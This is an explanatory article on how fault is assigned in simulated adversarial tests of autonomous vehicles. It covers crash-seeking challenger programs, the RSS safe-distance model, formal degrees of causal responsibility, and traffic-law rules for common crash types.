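# Assigning fault in adversarial tests of autonomous vehicles

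## Why it matters who caused a simulated crash

An autonomous vehicle runs on software that reads sensors, predicts what other road users will do and plans a path among them. Developers test much of this software in simulation, and one common kind of test is adversarial: they put the software into a simulated street and hand another road user, usually a car, to a program that tries to bring about a collision. The software under test, or the simulated car it drives, is the tested system. The hostile road user is the challenger, and everyone else on the simulated road is background traffic. (Research papers also write "ego" or "victim" for the tested system, and "attacker" or "adversary" for the challenger.)

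Developers use simulated adversarial tests because serious crashes are rare. Americans had an estimated 36,640 road deaths in 2025, or 1.10 for every 100 million miles, according to Truck News' *US traffic deaths decline again in 2025* (2026). In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, Kalra and Paddock (2016) examined what such rates mean for testing on real roads. If a vehicle has a chance p of a fatal crash in any one mile, its chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − p)^n. To show with 95% confidence that a vehicle does no worse than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, a developer has to drive it so far without a death that a vehicle with exactly that rate would have only a 5% chance of doing the same. That distance is 275 million miles, as reported in *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, a news article on the RAND work.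 A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover it. Kalra and Paddock found that some other demonstrations would take hundreds of billions of miles.

The rarity of dangerous events also makes it harder for vehicles to learn. Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, point out that most driving data contain almost no information about danger, and that a safer vehicle meets even fewer dangerous moments to learn from. Under some simplifying assumptions, they prove that if one sample in a million is dangerous, a training step that draws on all the data has at least a million times the variance of one that uses only the dangerous samples. In University of Michigan Engineering's *Self-driving cars* (2026), Henry Liu, who directs the university's test facility Mcity, describes a "seesaw problem" in which engineers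 train away one weakness and later find an unexpected side of it or a new weakness. Engineers therefore need many dangerous encounters after every change, and only simulation can supply them.

### Scenarios and challengers

A scenario is a complete description of one simulated encounter. *A Survey on Safety-Critical Driving Scenario Generation* (Ding, Xu and colleagues, 2022) divides it into the fixed surroundings (road shape, signs, traffic lights), the starting state of everything that moves, and what each moving thing then does. In practice, a scenario can be little more than a list of numbers. *Doppelgänger Test Generation for Revealing Bugs in Autonomous Driving Software* (Huai, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes each car by the points it must pass and when it sets off, each pedestrian by a route and a walking speed between 0.6 and 1.3 metres per second, and the traffic lights by their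 colours and the length of each phase. A program can change numbers like these, rerun the encounter and check whether the outcome got worse.

To search for worse scenarios, a generator needs a score for danger. In the notation of Ding and colleagues, F(x) is what the tested system does in scenario x, g measures danger, and the generator looks for the family of scenarios with the highest average g(F(x)). The score g might be the share of runs that end in a collision, or it might use time to collision, which is the gap to the car ahead divided by the closing speed. For example, a car 20 metres behind another and gaining 10 metres every second has a time to collision of two seconds. Most of the trouble over fault starts with the choice of g. If g rewards collisions, the easiest one for the generator to produce is often one in which the challenger simply drives into the tested system.

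Some generators search for scenarios that score highly. Huai and colleagues use a genetic algorithm, which simulates a batch of scenarios, favours the ones that score well, randomly changes them (by lengthening a yellow light or adding a car, for example) and repeats this for many generations.

Others use reinforcement learning, where the challenger decides move by move instead of following a fixed script. At each step it receives the *state*, a set of numbers describing the situation, and picks an *action*. It then receives a *reward*, a number that reflects how well the result fits the designers' goal. The *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns states into actions. Training repeats the encounter many times and shifts the policy toward actions that earned more reward over the whole run. *Generating Socially Acceptable Perturbations for Efficient Evaluation of Autonomous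 Vehicles* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2020) uses a highway simulator in which the state holds the relative positions and speeds of nearby cars. Once a second a driver picks one of twelve actions: hold speed, accelerate, brake or brake hard, each combined with keeping the lane or moving left or right. The tested system's policy stays fixed while the challenger trains. The study's new feature was that the challenger earned reward only for crashes in which the tested system was at fault.

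These tests change how other traffic behaves. A separate line of research, also called "adversarial", makes the vehicle misperceive its surroundings, even when other traffic does nothing wrong. Zhang and colleagues cite a team at the Chinese company Tencent that manipulated the video input of a Tesla Model S and made it switch lanes toward oncoming traffic. Ding and colleagues describe an object on a car's roof whose shape researchers adjusted until LiDAR (laser-ranging) detection missed the car.

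Tests of traffic behaviour usually give the vehicle accurate information about its surroundings and put it in difficult traffic. Huai and colleagues, for example, bypass the cameras and give each simulated vehicle the exact outlines of the others. A crash then cannot come from a misread image, which makes the planning software a more likely cause. Planning is a sensible place to look for faults, because a study they cite by Garcia and colleagues examined 499 bugs in two open-source driving systems and found more in planning than in any other module.

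### Two crashes that count the same

In one hypothetical run, the tested system is waiting at a red light when the challenger comes up behind at speed and hits it without braking. In another, the tested system turns left at a junction and collides with an oncoming challenger that is going straight at an ordinary speed with right of way. Each run counts as one collision. Huai and colleagues present nearly the same pair (in their version, the car ahead is moving when the other hits it) and conclude that the left turn reveals a defect in the software while the rear-end crash does not.

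A developer who counts both crashes as failures will look for the cause of the rear-end crash in code that works correctly. As Huai and colleagues note, developers have little control over road users who break traffic rules or deliberately try to hit the car. Changing the code might even do harm. A car that jumps forward whenever something approaches from behind would score better in this test, but it would be dangerous at a red light.

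The damage can go further when developers train driving systems on the generated crashes. Mei, Nie and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Attacks to Curricula* that if no action prevents the crash, every action earns the same large penalty, so the system cannot learn which action was better. It can still learn a general reluctance to drive, and they argue that such training produces over-cautious behaviour or collapses altogether.

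Their experiment supports this only in part. They trained one set of driving policies against an ordinary crash-seeking challenger and another against a challenger adjusted to leave a way out. In normal traffic, the second set crashed in 14.79% (± 2.57) of runs, compared with 15.95% (± 1.30) for the first, a gap smaller than the spread between training runs. In hostile traffic, the rates were 33.27% (± 1.34) and 35.77% (± 1.95), which is more convincing. The second set also completed about two percentage points more of the route in both settings. None of these figures measures timidity directly. The small effect is not surprising, because only about 4% of the ordinary challenger's scenarios counted as unsolvable. That 4% is probably too low, because the rule-based "expert" used to judge what was solvable could look up the exact future position of every other car.

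Near misses don't present this difficulty, because each one proves that a crash could be avoided. According to Liu, they are also a thousand times as common as crashes in simulated testing, and his team got better results from training on both.

Fault also matters for claims about safety. A company or regulator that reads "1,000 collisions in simulation" wants to know how many count against the vehicle. In *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026) took crashes from three crash-seeking generators and reran each one with a model of a careful driver in place of the tested system. The model avoided the crash in 7.3% of cases from one generator, 21.1% from another and 44.8% from the third. At those rates, the tested system might be at fault in anywhere from 73 to 448 of the 1,000 collisions, depending on which generator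 produced them.

These percentages call for some caution. Xiao and colleagues were promoting their own generator, and their model driver can only brake along the car's original path, so they count a crash as unavoidable even if a person would have steered around it. But even if the true shares were twice as high, the raw crash count would still be nearly useless as a measure of the vehicle.

### Four questions about one crash

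"Whose crash was it?" is really several questions, and people who work on this problem do not always say which one they are answering.

One question is who broke a rule. *Fault*, in this sense, is a breach of a driving rule that led to the crash, whether the rule comes from a traffic code or from a mathematical model of safe driving. To assign it, someone has to compare each driver's actions with what the rule required. The challenger is at fault in the red-light crash, and the tested system is at fault in the left-turn crash. Assigning fault is harder when more cars are involved. *KG-ASG* (2026), a paper on multi-vehicle tests, observes that existing methods often fail to separate the vehicle responsible for the final conflict from others that merely blocked the road or added pressure.

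Whether a crash was physically avoidable is a separate question from who broke a rule. A crash is avoidable if some possible action of the tested system would have prevented it. In *FREA*, Chen, Lei and colleagues (2024) call a collision unavoidable when no driving policy could have kept the car safe. In their example of a challenger on a two-lane road, the tested system is never in difficulty if the challenger drives mildly, but cannot avoid a crash if the challenger is too aggressive. A useful test lies between these extremes, where the tested system is close to the limit but can still escape. A car that runs a red light may do so early enough for the tested system to brake, which makes the crash avoidable but still the other driver's fault. Conversely, Mei and colleagues warn that a challenger can behave quite plausibly and still leave the tested system no reasonable way out.

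Blaming the tested system whenever "some possible action" would have avoided the crash is a severe standard, because a computer given every other car's next move can escape situations that no human could. Researchers therefore ask whether a competent human driver would have avoided the crash. They replace the tested system with a *reference driver*, a computer model of such a person with a realistic reaction time and limited braking. If the tested system crashes and the reference driver does not, the crash is *attributable* to the tested system. The verdict depends on which model is used. When Xiao and colleagues applied three reference models to crashes from their own generator, all three gave the same verdict on about 76% of them.

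The remaining question is whether the challenger behaves as real drivers do. *RCG* (2025), which tries to base challengers on the structure of real crashes, reports that methods that push too hard to bring vehicles close to collision often produce unrealistic driving. Liu and Feng add that inaccurate simulated behaviour can make a vehicle look either safer or more dangerous than it is. How much realism a test needs depends on its purpose. *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (2025) says that a targeted stress test may call for extreme behaviour, while training needs challengers that are both difficult and believable.

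When researchers write that the tested system is "responsible" for a simulated crash, they mean that it failed a standard they chose, even if they borrowed that standard from law. They do not mean that it is legally liable, since a simulated crash has no victim and nobody to sue. Legal liability determines who must pay for harm or face a penalty. A court or an insurer decides it from evidence about a particular event, under the law of a particular place. A court may divide it between two drivers, or place it on a manufacturer whose car broke no traffic rule.

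Zhang and colleagues describe a crash that shows how much the answers can differ. The tested system is partway through a lane change on a highway, with one car close ahead and another close behind. At this point it will either hit the car in front or be hit by the car behind. It abandons the lane change and hits the car in front.

By the usual rule for rear-end crashes, the tested system is at fault. If it had braked instead, there would still have been a crash, but the following driver would have been at fault. The tested system's training reward treated these outcomes the same, so it was not trained to prefer either. By that last moment it could not avoid a crash, but a few seconds earlier it quite possibly could have, by staying in its lane or keeping a larger gap. A competent human might never have started the manoeuvre, but checking this would require running a reference driver through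 the encounter, and the result would depend on when that driver took over. Whether the crash counts as a failure of the tested system therefore depends on how far back from the impact one looks. The challenger also helped set up the crash. Its reward penalised it for crashing into others itself, but Zhang and colleagues did not compare its manoeuvres with recordings of human driving.

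## Formal definitions of fault and shared responsibility

A formal definition of fault must specify in advance how far before an impact to look and what duties each driver had to the other from that moment on.

The best-known formal definition of fault is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) developed it at Mobileye, a self-driving technology company, and set it out in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. Researchers still build on it. For example, *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) uses RSS to assess driving software that runs partly outside the car.

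Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider a car on a busy highway with other cars close on every side. If one of them swerves into it, the car cannot avoid a crash, and the only way to rule out such situations is to stay off the road. They therefore aim for a weaker guarantee, that the car never causes a crash and makes up for the reasonable mistakes of others. They base the meaning of "reasonable" on the *duty of care* in tort law, the obligation to take reasonable care when one's actions could hurt others. Nobody could drive while preparing for everything that others might do, so drivers assume some limits on how badly others will behave, and RSS defines those limits numerically.

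It formalises five common-sense rules:

1. Do not hit the car in front.
2. Do not cut in recklessly.
3. Right of way is something others give you, not something you take.
4. Be careful where you cannot see well.
5. If you can avoid a crash without causing another, you must.

### The safe distance

For the first rule, take two cars in one lane. In the worst reasonable case, the front car suddenly brakes hard. The rear car needs time to respond, may even be accelerating during that time, and then brakes only moderately. The gap is safe if the cars still do not touch. The smallest such gap is

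d_min = max(0, v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)² / (2·b_min) − v_f² / (2·b_max))

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The symbol a is the most the rear car may accelerate during that time, b_min is the least it must brake afterwards, and b_max is the hardest braking by the front car that it must allow for. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers while responding. The third is its braking distance from the speed it has then reached. The last term subtracts the front car's braking distance, because that car also moves forward as it brakes.

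The proof only needs to cover the gap at the start and at the end, because the gap is smallest at one of those two moments. If the cars ever reach the same speed, the front car is slower from then on because it brakes harder, so the gap shrinks until both cars stop.

Suppose a car at 30 m/s is behind one at 22 m/s, with a response time of 0.5 seconds, a = 3, b_min = 4 and b_max = 8 m/s². The rear car travels 15.4 metres while responding and speeds up to 31.5 m/s. It then needs 31.5² / 8 = 124.0 metres to stop, while the front car needs 22² / 16 = 30.25 metres. The safe distance is 15.4 + 124.0 − 30.25, or about 109 metres.

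Changing one number at a time moves the result a long way:

| Change to the example | Safe distance |
|---|---|
| None | 109 m |
| Response time of 1.5 s instead of 0.5 s | 167 m |
| Rear car must brake at 6 m/s² instead of 4 | 68 m |
| Front car brakes at no more than 5 m/s² instead of 8 | 91 m |
| Front car might stop on the spot (no limit on b_max) | 139 m |

*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022), an introduction to the model for logicians, quotes sample values of 0.3 seconds and 2, 4 and 8 m/s², which give a distance of 96 metres.

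The safe lateral distance is defined in the same way. Each car may accelerate toward the other for the response time ρ and must then brake sideways until it stops drifting. A car moving toward its neighbour at speed u covers u·ρ + ½·a_lat·ρ² + (u + a_lat·ρ)² / (2·b_lat), where a_lat and b_lat are the sideways acceleration and braking. The safe lateral distance is the sum of this for both cars, plus a small margin μ because no car holds a perfectly straight line. For example, if two cars drift toward each other at 1 m/s each, with a response time of 0.5 seconds and sideways acceleration and braking both at 1 m/s², each covers 1.75 metres. With a margin of 0.2 metres, they need 3.7 metres between them.

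### Blame time

Two cars can collide only if they are close both lengthwise and sideways, so a situation is dangerous only when both distances are unsafe at once. Cars side by side on a highway are too close lengthwise but usually have a safe distance sideways. A car following another is too close sideways but usually has a safe distance lengthwise. Danger begins when the second distance also becomes unsafe. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call this moment the danger threshold or *blame time*, t_b = max(t_long, t_lat), where t_long and t_lat are the times at which the lengthwise and sideways distances became unsafe.

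Each driver's duties then depend on which distance became unsafe last. If it was the lengthwise distance, the rear car may accelerate by no more than *a* during the response time and must then brake by at least *b_min* until the gap is safe again. The front car must not brake harder than *b_max*. (If they are driving toward each other, both must brake, the one on the wrong side of the road harder.) If the sideways distance became unsafe last, both cars must stop moving sideways toward each other. These duties are the *proper response*, and a road user who fails to carry them out is responsible for the crash.

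Two crashes that look alike at impact can therefore be the fault of different cars, depending on the order of events. Suppose a car changes lanes and another hits it from behind. If the first car moved over when it was barely ahead, the lengthwise distance was already unsafe and the sideways distance became unsafe last. The car going straight had no sideways movement to stop, so the car that cut in is responsible. If the first car moved over far ahead, the sideways distance became unsafe first, and danger began only when the follower closed the gap. The follower is then responsible because it should have braked.

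This also helps with the abandoned lane change that Zhang and colleagues describe. Under RSS, the tested system is responsible for a collision with either the car ahead or the car behind if both gaps were already too short when it began to cross and it kept crossing after the response time.

Rule five adds a duty for the driver who is in the right. If the other party is not responding properly and a safe way out exists, such as harder braking or a swerve that endangers nobody else, the proper response includes taking it. (Some test designers use a simpler duty, *minimal evasive effort*, the least action one expects of a driver in an imminent crash.)

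Changing the parameters can change who is at fault, even when everyone drives the same way. Suppose a loaded lorry travelling at 30 m/s is 110 metres behind the car from the example. It can brake at no more than 4 m/s² and has no free lane beside it. The car brakes at 10 m/s² and stops in 24 metres. The lorry accelerates for the permitted half-second, then brakes fully. It needs about 140 metres to stop but has only 134. If b_max is 8 m/s², the lorry kept a safe distance and responded properly, so the driver in front is responsible for braking too hard. If a regulator had set b_max at 10 m/s², the safe distance would have been 115 metres. The gap would have fallen below that about 0.65 seconds before the car braked, so the lorry should already have been slowing down, and the crash would be its responsibility.

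### What the proofs establish

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that if everyone makes the proper response, nobody collides. Every crash follows a dangerous moment, which itself follows a safe one. Starting from that safe moment, proper responses either end the danger or stop the cars before they touch. The same argument applies to every later danger.

The argument treats road users in pairs and works only because a driver's duties to different neighbours never conflict. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical extra duty to speed up a little whenever someone approaches fast from behind. If the car ahead were braking, a driver with that duty would have to accelerate and brake at the same time. The basic duties therefore never require a car at a red light to jump forward out of a challenger's way, although rule five, read literally, could require it if the junction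 were empty.

It follows that after any crash between road users who could see each other, at least one of them failed to respond properly. This may not hold when road users are hidden from each other. Suppose a car follows another at a safe distance, and the leader swerves at the last moment around a stationary vehicle. The follower cannot stop or swerve in time and hits the stationary vehicle. The follower was entitled to assume that the leader was keeping a safe distance from whatever lay ahead, so the follower is not responsible. The leader behaved improperly but was not in the crash. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues concede that this crash has "no clear responsibility". A challenger could easily learn to produce such a crash, and a program that sorts crashes by fault would need a third label for it.

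Hasuo makes a more basic criticism. He separates the mathematical part of RSS (safe distances and proper responses) from the five common-sense rules, which he calls responsibility principles. He proves, for two cars in one lane, that a car with a safe gap avoids a collision by making the proper response. He also states a responsibility "theorem", that such a car obeys the five principles, but adds that it is not a theorem in the rigorous sense because the principles are not formally defined. Instead of a proof, he gives a two-sentence informal argument that principles one and five hold because there is no collision, and that the other three do not apply to two cars in one lane. Hasuo still thinks such arguments are valuable for explaining a system to the public and for attributing liability.

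The criticism does not invalidate the collision proof. The model also defines "responsible" exactly, as having failed to make the proper response. But nobody has shown that this failure is what people mean by cutting in recklessly or taking right of way. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want the model to be *sound*, meaning that it agrees with how humans interpret the law. Establishing that agreement requires evidence about people's interpretations, which a proof cannot provide. Without that evidence, a verdict under RSS shows only that a driver broke a numerical limit.

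Two later projects narrow the gap. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) argues that nobody can derive the consequences of the RSS rules because they are not in logical form, and restates them in deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. It omits the equations of motion so that its conclusions do not depend on them. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) keeps the equations and uses KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine discrete decisions with continuous motion, to prove that the lengthwise rules prevent collisions. This addresses Hasuo's worry about human error in the hand-written proofs, but only for traffic in one lane. It does not address his point about responsibility, because the proof concerns collisions and not the meaning of the five principles.

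### Other objections and the replies

One objection to RSS is that someone has to choose its parameter values. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept this. A high b_max covers more of what other drivers might do but produces very timid driving, and with no limit a car would have to treat every vehicle ahead as if it were standing still. They want regulators to set the values, but in research the experimenter sets them. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) build RSS into a challenger's reward in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, and warn that the parameters affect which failures a search finds.

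A related objection is that the required gaps are far too long. With the parameters of the worked example, two cars travelling at 30 m/s need 83 metres between them, or 2.8 seconds. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues remark that highway drivers commonly keep much less than 45 metres. By this standard, ordinary drivers spend much of their time in a dangerous situation and ought to be braking, and a tested system that drove like them would be responsible for many crashes.

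*Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) replies that a following car should assume the reasonable braking of a human driver, not that of a race car, and that the parameters can follow local expectations. *Vision Zero* (2019), which extends RSS to driver-assistance systems, likewise includes agile driving that does not block traffic among its aims. The arithmetic partly supports them. If the rear car must brake at 7 m/s² instead of 4, the gap at equal speeds falls from 83 metres to 30, or one second of travel. But this defends RSS as a framework that can fit many standards, without settling which standard is right for judging fault.

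The safe-distance formula needs a correction when the rear car brakes harder than the vehicle ahead. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues suggest a higher b_min for automated cars because they can brake more effectively than typical human drivers, but Hasuo points out that the proof depends on b_min being smaller than b_max. Suppose an automated car that must brake at 8 m/s² follows a lorry that can brake at no more than 4 m/s², with the other numbers as before. The formula gives a safe distance of about 17 metres. With a gap of 18 metres, the car's calculated stopping point is behind the lorry's, but the car would hit the lorry before either stopped, because it is faster at first and would gain more than 21 metres before their speeds matched.

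*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) points out that the formula is only as accurate as the figures put into it, and that a safe distance on an icy hill is very different from one on flat, dry pavement. If ice cut both braking figures in the worked example to a quarter of their values, the distance would grow from 109 metres to about 390. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues allow for different parameters on wet or icy roads, but a car can use them only if it can detect the road's condition. The 2019 paper also warns that changing conditions can make cars unsafe even while each is following the rules, and it proposes a distance equation for cases that the original analysis left out. Most simulated tests avoid the measurement problem because the simulator specifies the friction of its roads, but the tested system may not have been able to determine that friction.

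At junctions, cars no longer share one lane. A car approaching on a side road has a high sideways speed relative to the main road, so under the basic rules a main-road driver would have to slow down for every car on every side road. Where routes curve differently, a driver can also have contradictory duties towards two neighbouring cars, to go straight on for one and to follow the bend for the other. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore measure every braking duty along the driver's own route, so that the duties can be combined, and give some routes priority. A car on a lower-priority route is at a safe distance as long as it can still stop before the crossing. If it no longer can, it must brake, while the car with priority may drive normally.

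A green light also gives a driver priority but not permission to hit someone. The driver must stop for a car stuck in the junction on a red light if there is room to do so. The driver must also brake for a pedestrian who steps out against the light at a safe distance, but is not responsible if the distance is already too short.

Each new kind of encounter needs its own rule and its own proof, and Hasuo notes that the number of driving situations is huge. In the meantime, he suggests using RSS as a supervisor. A complex program drives until the car is about to lose its safe distance, and a simple one then takes over and makes the proper response. This is a sensible way to protect a car, but it is less helpful for judging crashes, because RSS can't assign fault in a crash that no rule covers.

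### Crashes with several causes

RSS can assign responsibility to both drivers, but it cannot rank their contributions. It also covers only the two who collided, so the leader who swerved is assigned no responsibility. *What's my role?* (Ryan, Porter and colleagues, 2024) helps to explain the limitation. It distinguishes role responsibility (the duties that come with a position) from causal, legal and moral responsibility. RSS gives one set of duties to the car behind and another to the car cutting in, but how much each driver contributed to the crash is a question of causal responsibility.

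In 2004, the computer scientists Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, proposed a way to measure this. The simplest test of a cause is to ask whether the outcome would have happened without it. That test fails when there are spare causes. If a candidate wins by 11 votes to 0, no single voter made the difference, yet it would be odd to say that nobody's vote caused the victory. Chockler and Halpern therefore ask how many other things would have to change before this one made the difference. If the smallest such number is k, the *degree of responsibility* is

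1 / (k + 1)

and it is 0 for anything that is not a cause. In the 11–0 election, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote became decisive, so each voter's degree is 1/6. In a 6–5 election every winning vote is already decisive, k is 0 and each voter has degree 1.

Suppose the tested system is in the left lane of a three-lane highway and a challenger is level with it in the right lane. Both move into the empty middle lane at the same moment and collide. If either had stayed in its lane, there would have been no crash, so k is 0 for both and each has degree 1. The degrees are not shares and need not add up to one. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, gives the same result for a forest fire that needs both a lightning strike and an arsonist's match. If either would have been enough, each has degree 1/2. The traffic equivalent is a third car already in the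 middle lane, which either of the others would have hit by moving over. Whether a crash happened would then depend on one car's lane change only if the other car had stayed in its lane.

Chockler and Halpern seem to have made a mistake on this point. They describe a porch that can bear 999 pounds and collapses when one person dumps 900 pounds of garbage on it and another dumps 100, and they give each person a degree of responsibility of 1/2. But removing either load would have saved the porch, so by their own formula each person's degree is 1. They then propose weighting the causes by size, with degree wt(X) / (wt(W) + wt(X)), where W is the lightest set of other things that must change. This doesn't distinguish between the two people either, because nothing else has to change, so W is empty and each person's degree is again 1.

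The formula therefore doesn't determine each party's share of responsibility when both actions were necessary, as is usually the case in crashes between two moving cars. Halpern was then exploring one alternative, the Shapley value from game theory, which averages what each party adds over every order in which the parties could join. In either order, the first lane change adds nothing and the second adds the crash, so each car would get one half.

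A worse difficulty is that a driver who did nothing wrong can also have degree 1. In the left-turn crash, the tested system turns across an oncoming car that has right of way. The collision would not have happened if the oncoming car had stopped for no reason, so both cars again have degree 1. Halpern's 2014 review offers a remedy, which is to consider only those preventive changes that lead to situations at least as normal as what really happened, where "normal" can mean frequent, morally proper or in line with a convention. A car with right of way that stops for no reason is less normal than one that drives on, so the oncoming driver no longer counts as a cause. The tested system keeps degree 1 because it could have waited, which is normal.

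This lets traffic rules enter the causal account, along with much of the argument about which rules to use. Halpern acknowledges the worry that someone who chooses what counts as normal can make almost any cause disappear. For the two lane-changers, staying in lane is at least as normal as leaving it, so both remain at 1.

### What each driver could have known

Degree of responsibility assumes that all the facts are known. Chockler and Halpern reserve the word *blame* for a measure that takes account of what the agent knew before acting. For each situation the agent thought possible, they multiply the agent's degree of responsibility by the probability the agent gave that situation, then add up the results. In their example, one marksman in a firing squad of ten has live bullets, but none of them knows which one. The marksman with live bullets has degree of responsibility 1 for the death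 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

For the lane change, let p be the probability, given what the tested system could observe, that the other car would move over at the same time. The tested system's degree of responsibility is 1 if the other car moves over and 0 if it stays in its lane, since there is then no crash. The tested system's degree of blame is therefore p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p. This might be 0.01 if the other car showed no signal or drift, and 0.6 if it had been signalling for three seconds. The two cars can have very different degrees of blame for a crash even when their degrees of responsibility are equal.

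A low estimate of the risk is a poor excuse if the tested system failed to look. Chockler and Halpern discuss a doctor who gives a patient a drug without knowing its side effects. The doctor has no blame if he is judged by what he believed, but a great deal if he is judged by what he would have believed after checking the literature and the patient's blood pressure. For a vehicle, the corresponding estimate is the one a careful driver would have formed from the same view of the road.

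In an adversarial test, a trained challenger may change lanes nearly every time the tested system does, so p estimated from the test runs is close to 1. A vehicle built for ordinary traffic has no reason to expect that, so a fair estimate has to come from how often real drivers change lanes in such a position, given what was visible.

The yes-or-no label that most test programs need cannot record all this, and it also depends on whether the test is that the tested system broke a rule or that it alone did. Under RSS, the tested system broke a rule if it kept moving sideways after the response time, and so did the challenger if it also kept moving. A generator that checks only whether the tested system broke a rule will reward the challenger for crashes that it did just as much to cause. One that requires a blameless challenger will discard this crash, and with it the useful finding that the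 tested system does not watch for cars entering from the far side. Either way, the label is the same whether the challenger signalled for three seconds or gave no warning.

Graded measures have their own drawbacks. Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, notes that exact degrees of responsibility are intractable to compute for all but very small systems, although they are easy to compute for two or three cars with a few choices each. She also acknowledges that these definitions do not match the law. In American tort law, for example, a wrongdoer's responsibility often does not shrink when someone else also caused the injury.

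Recent work uses probabilities instead of counting changes. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) studies agents that weigh the responsibility they might incur against their expected rewards. *CARGO* (2026), on cooperative driving, measures a vehicle's responsibility by how much its action raised the risk of very bad outcomes, compared with a safer policy that stays close to the vehicle's usual behaviour. For the two lane-changers, this measure could score a car that had room to wait differently from one whose lane was ending. The score depends on the choice of safer policy, much as an RSS verdict depends on b_max.

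*Learning Probabilistic Responsibility Allocations for Multi-Agent Interactions* (2026) uses recorded human behaviour to learn how road users divide the work of staying safe. It produces a range of likely divisions instead of a single one, which suits situations where either driver might reasonably have given way. "Responsibility" here means how far someone deviates from their preferred action to keep everyone safe, so a driver who brakes to let another into the middle lane scores higher than the one who pushes in. Using these scores to assign fault in a test would wrongly blame the driver who braked.

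## What traffic law says about fault, and how it is turned into test criteria

RSS quantifies the duty of care, but drivers already have duties under traffic law. Traffic codes set out what each driver must do but rarely assign blame for a collision, so police, insurers and courts look at the crash to identify which duty a driver neglected. In the four kinds of crash that simulations produce most often, these duties usually provide an initial reason to blame one driver, though it is not always conclusive.

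### Four common crashes

When one car runs into the back of another, suspicion falls on the rear driver. Article 43 of China's Road Traffic Safety Law requires that driver to keep enough distance for emergency braking. Section 21703 of the California Vehicle Code forbids following more closely than is "reasonable and prudent" for the speed, the traffic and the condition of the road. Huai and colleagues note that in California the car in front is almost never at fault in these collisions.

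Under Germany's road traffic regulations, the presumption that the rear driver is at fault can fail. Section 4 requires rear drivers to keep a gap that normally lets them stop even if the car ahead brakes suddenly, but it also forbids the driver ahead to brake hard without a compelling reason. This ban resembles the limit b_max in RSS but gives no number. A driver who brakes to frighten a tailgater therefore also breaks the rule, and a court can divide the loss. Germany's Federal Court of Justice held in 2011 that courts should not infer the rear driver's fault from a rear-end motorway crash alone if the car ahead had just changed lanes and the evidence does not establish what else happened.

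In a cut-in, the driver who changed lanes is the first to be considered at fault. Article 44 of the implementing regulations of China's traffic law forbids that driver to disrupt traffic in the new lane, and section 22107 of the California Vehicle Code forbids moving sideways until it is reasonably safe. The driver already in the lane may share the fault, for example by speeding up to close the gap.

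Zhang and colleagues distinguish a cut-in from an ordinary rear-end collision by the cars' positions one simulation step before impact. If a car is still crossing the lane marking at that point and hits a car in the lane it is entering, they hold the crossing car responsible. If it has just finished crossing, they hold the car behind responsible, however short the gap was, though a court could also consider earlier events.

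According to Zhang and colleagues, two cars that move into the same lane from opposite sides are both at fault, but the car on the left is mainly responsible because Chinese law requires it to yield to the car on the right. California's section 22107 applies to both drivers and gives neither side priority, so the same simulated crash could get a different label there.

Failure to yield is simpler when one car turns left across another going straight. Article 38 of the Chinese regulations allows cars to turn on a green light only if they do not hinder traffic going straight or crossing pedestrians. Section 21801 of the California code requires a left-turning driver to yield to oncoming vehicles that are close enough to be a hazard. The two laws can differ when the oncoming car is turning right into the same street. At a Chinese junction without traffic lights, Article 52 requires the right-turning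 car to let the left-turning one go first, whereas in California the left-turning driver yields. A test program that applied one country's rule in the other would assign fault to the wrong car.

A driver who has priority can still be at fault. Section 11 of the German regulations requires drivers to give up their priority when the traffic situation demands it. In California, a left-turning driver who has yielded and signalled may complete the turn, and oncoming drivers must then yield. A challenger that accelerates towards a car halfway through its turn may be partly or wholly at fault.

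### From a broken rule to a liable party

Suppose that the oncoming car in the left-turn crash was going 70 km/h in a 50 km/h zone, and its driver was hurt. Both drivers broke a traffic rule, one by failing to yield and the other by speeding, but this does not determine who pays.

*Negligence* is a failure to take reasonable care that causes someone harm. Breaking a traffic rule is strong evidence of negligence but does not always amount to it. Under section 669 of California's Evidence Code, a court presumes negligence if someone broke a safety law and so caused the kind of harm that the law is meant to prevent. The person can rebut this by showing that they did what a prudent person who wanted to obey the law might have done in the circumstances. A driver who crossed the centre line to avoid hitting a child could make this argument. A driver can also obey every specific rule and still be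 negligent, for instance by driving at exactly the speed limit past children who are chasing a ball.

*Comparative fault* divides the loss between negligent parties. If a California jury puts 30% of the fault on a speeding driver whose injuries cost $50,000, that driver recovers $35,000. A few American states, including Maryland and Virginia, keep an older rule under which a claimant who was at all negligent usually recovers nothing. Under section 17 of Germany's Road Traffic Act, courts weigh how far each vehicle contributed to the damage when they divide the loss. A vehicle's keeper does not share in the loss if the accident was unavoidable even with all the care the circumstances required, so avoidability is a legal question as well as a physical one.

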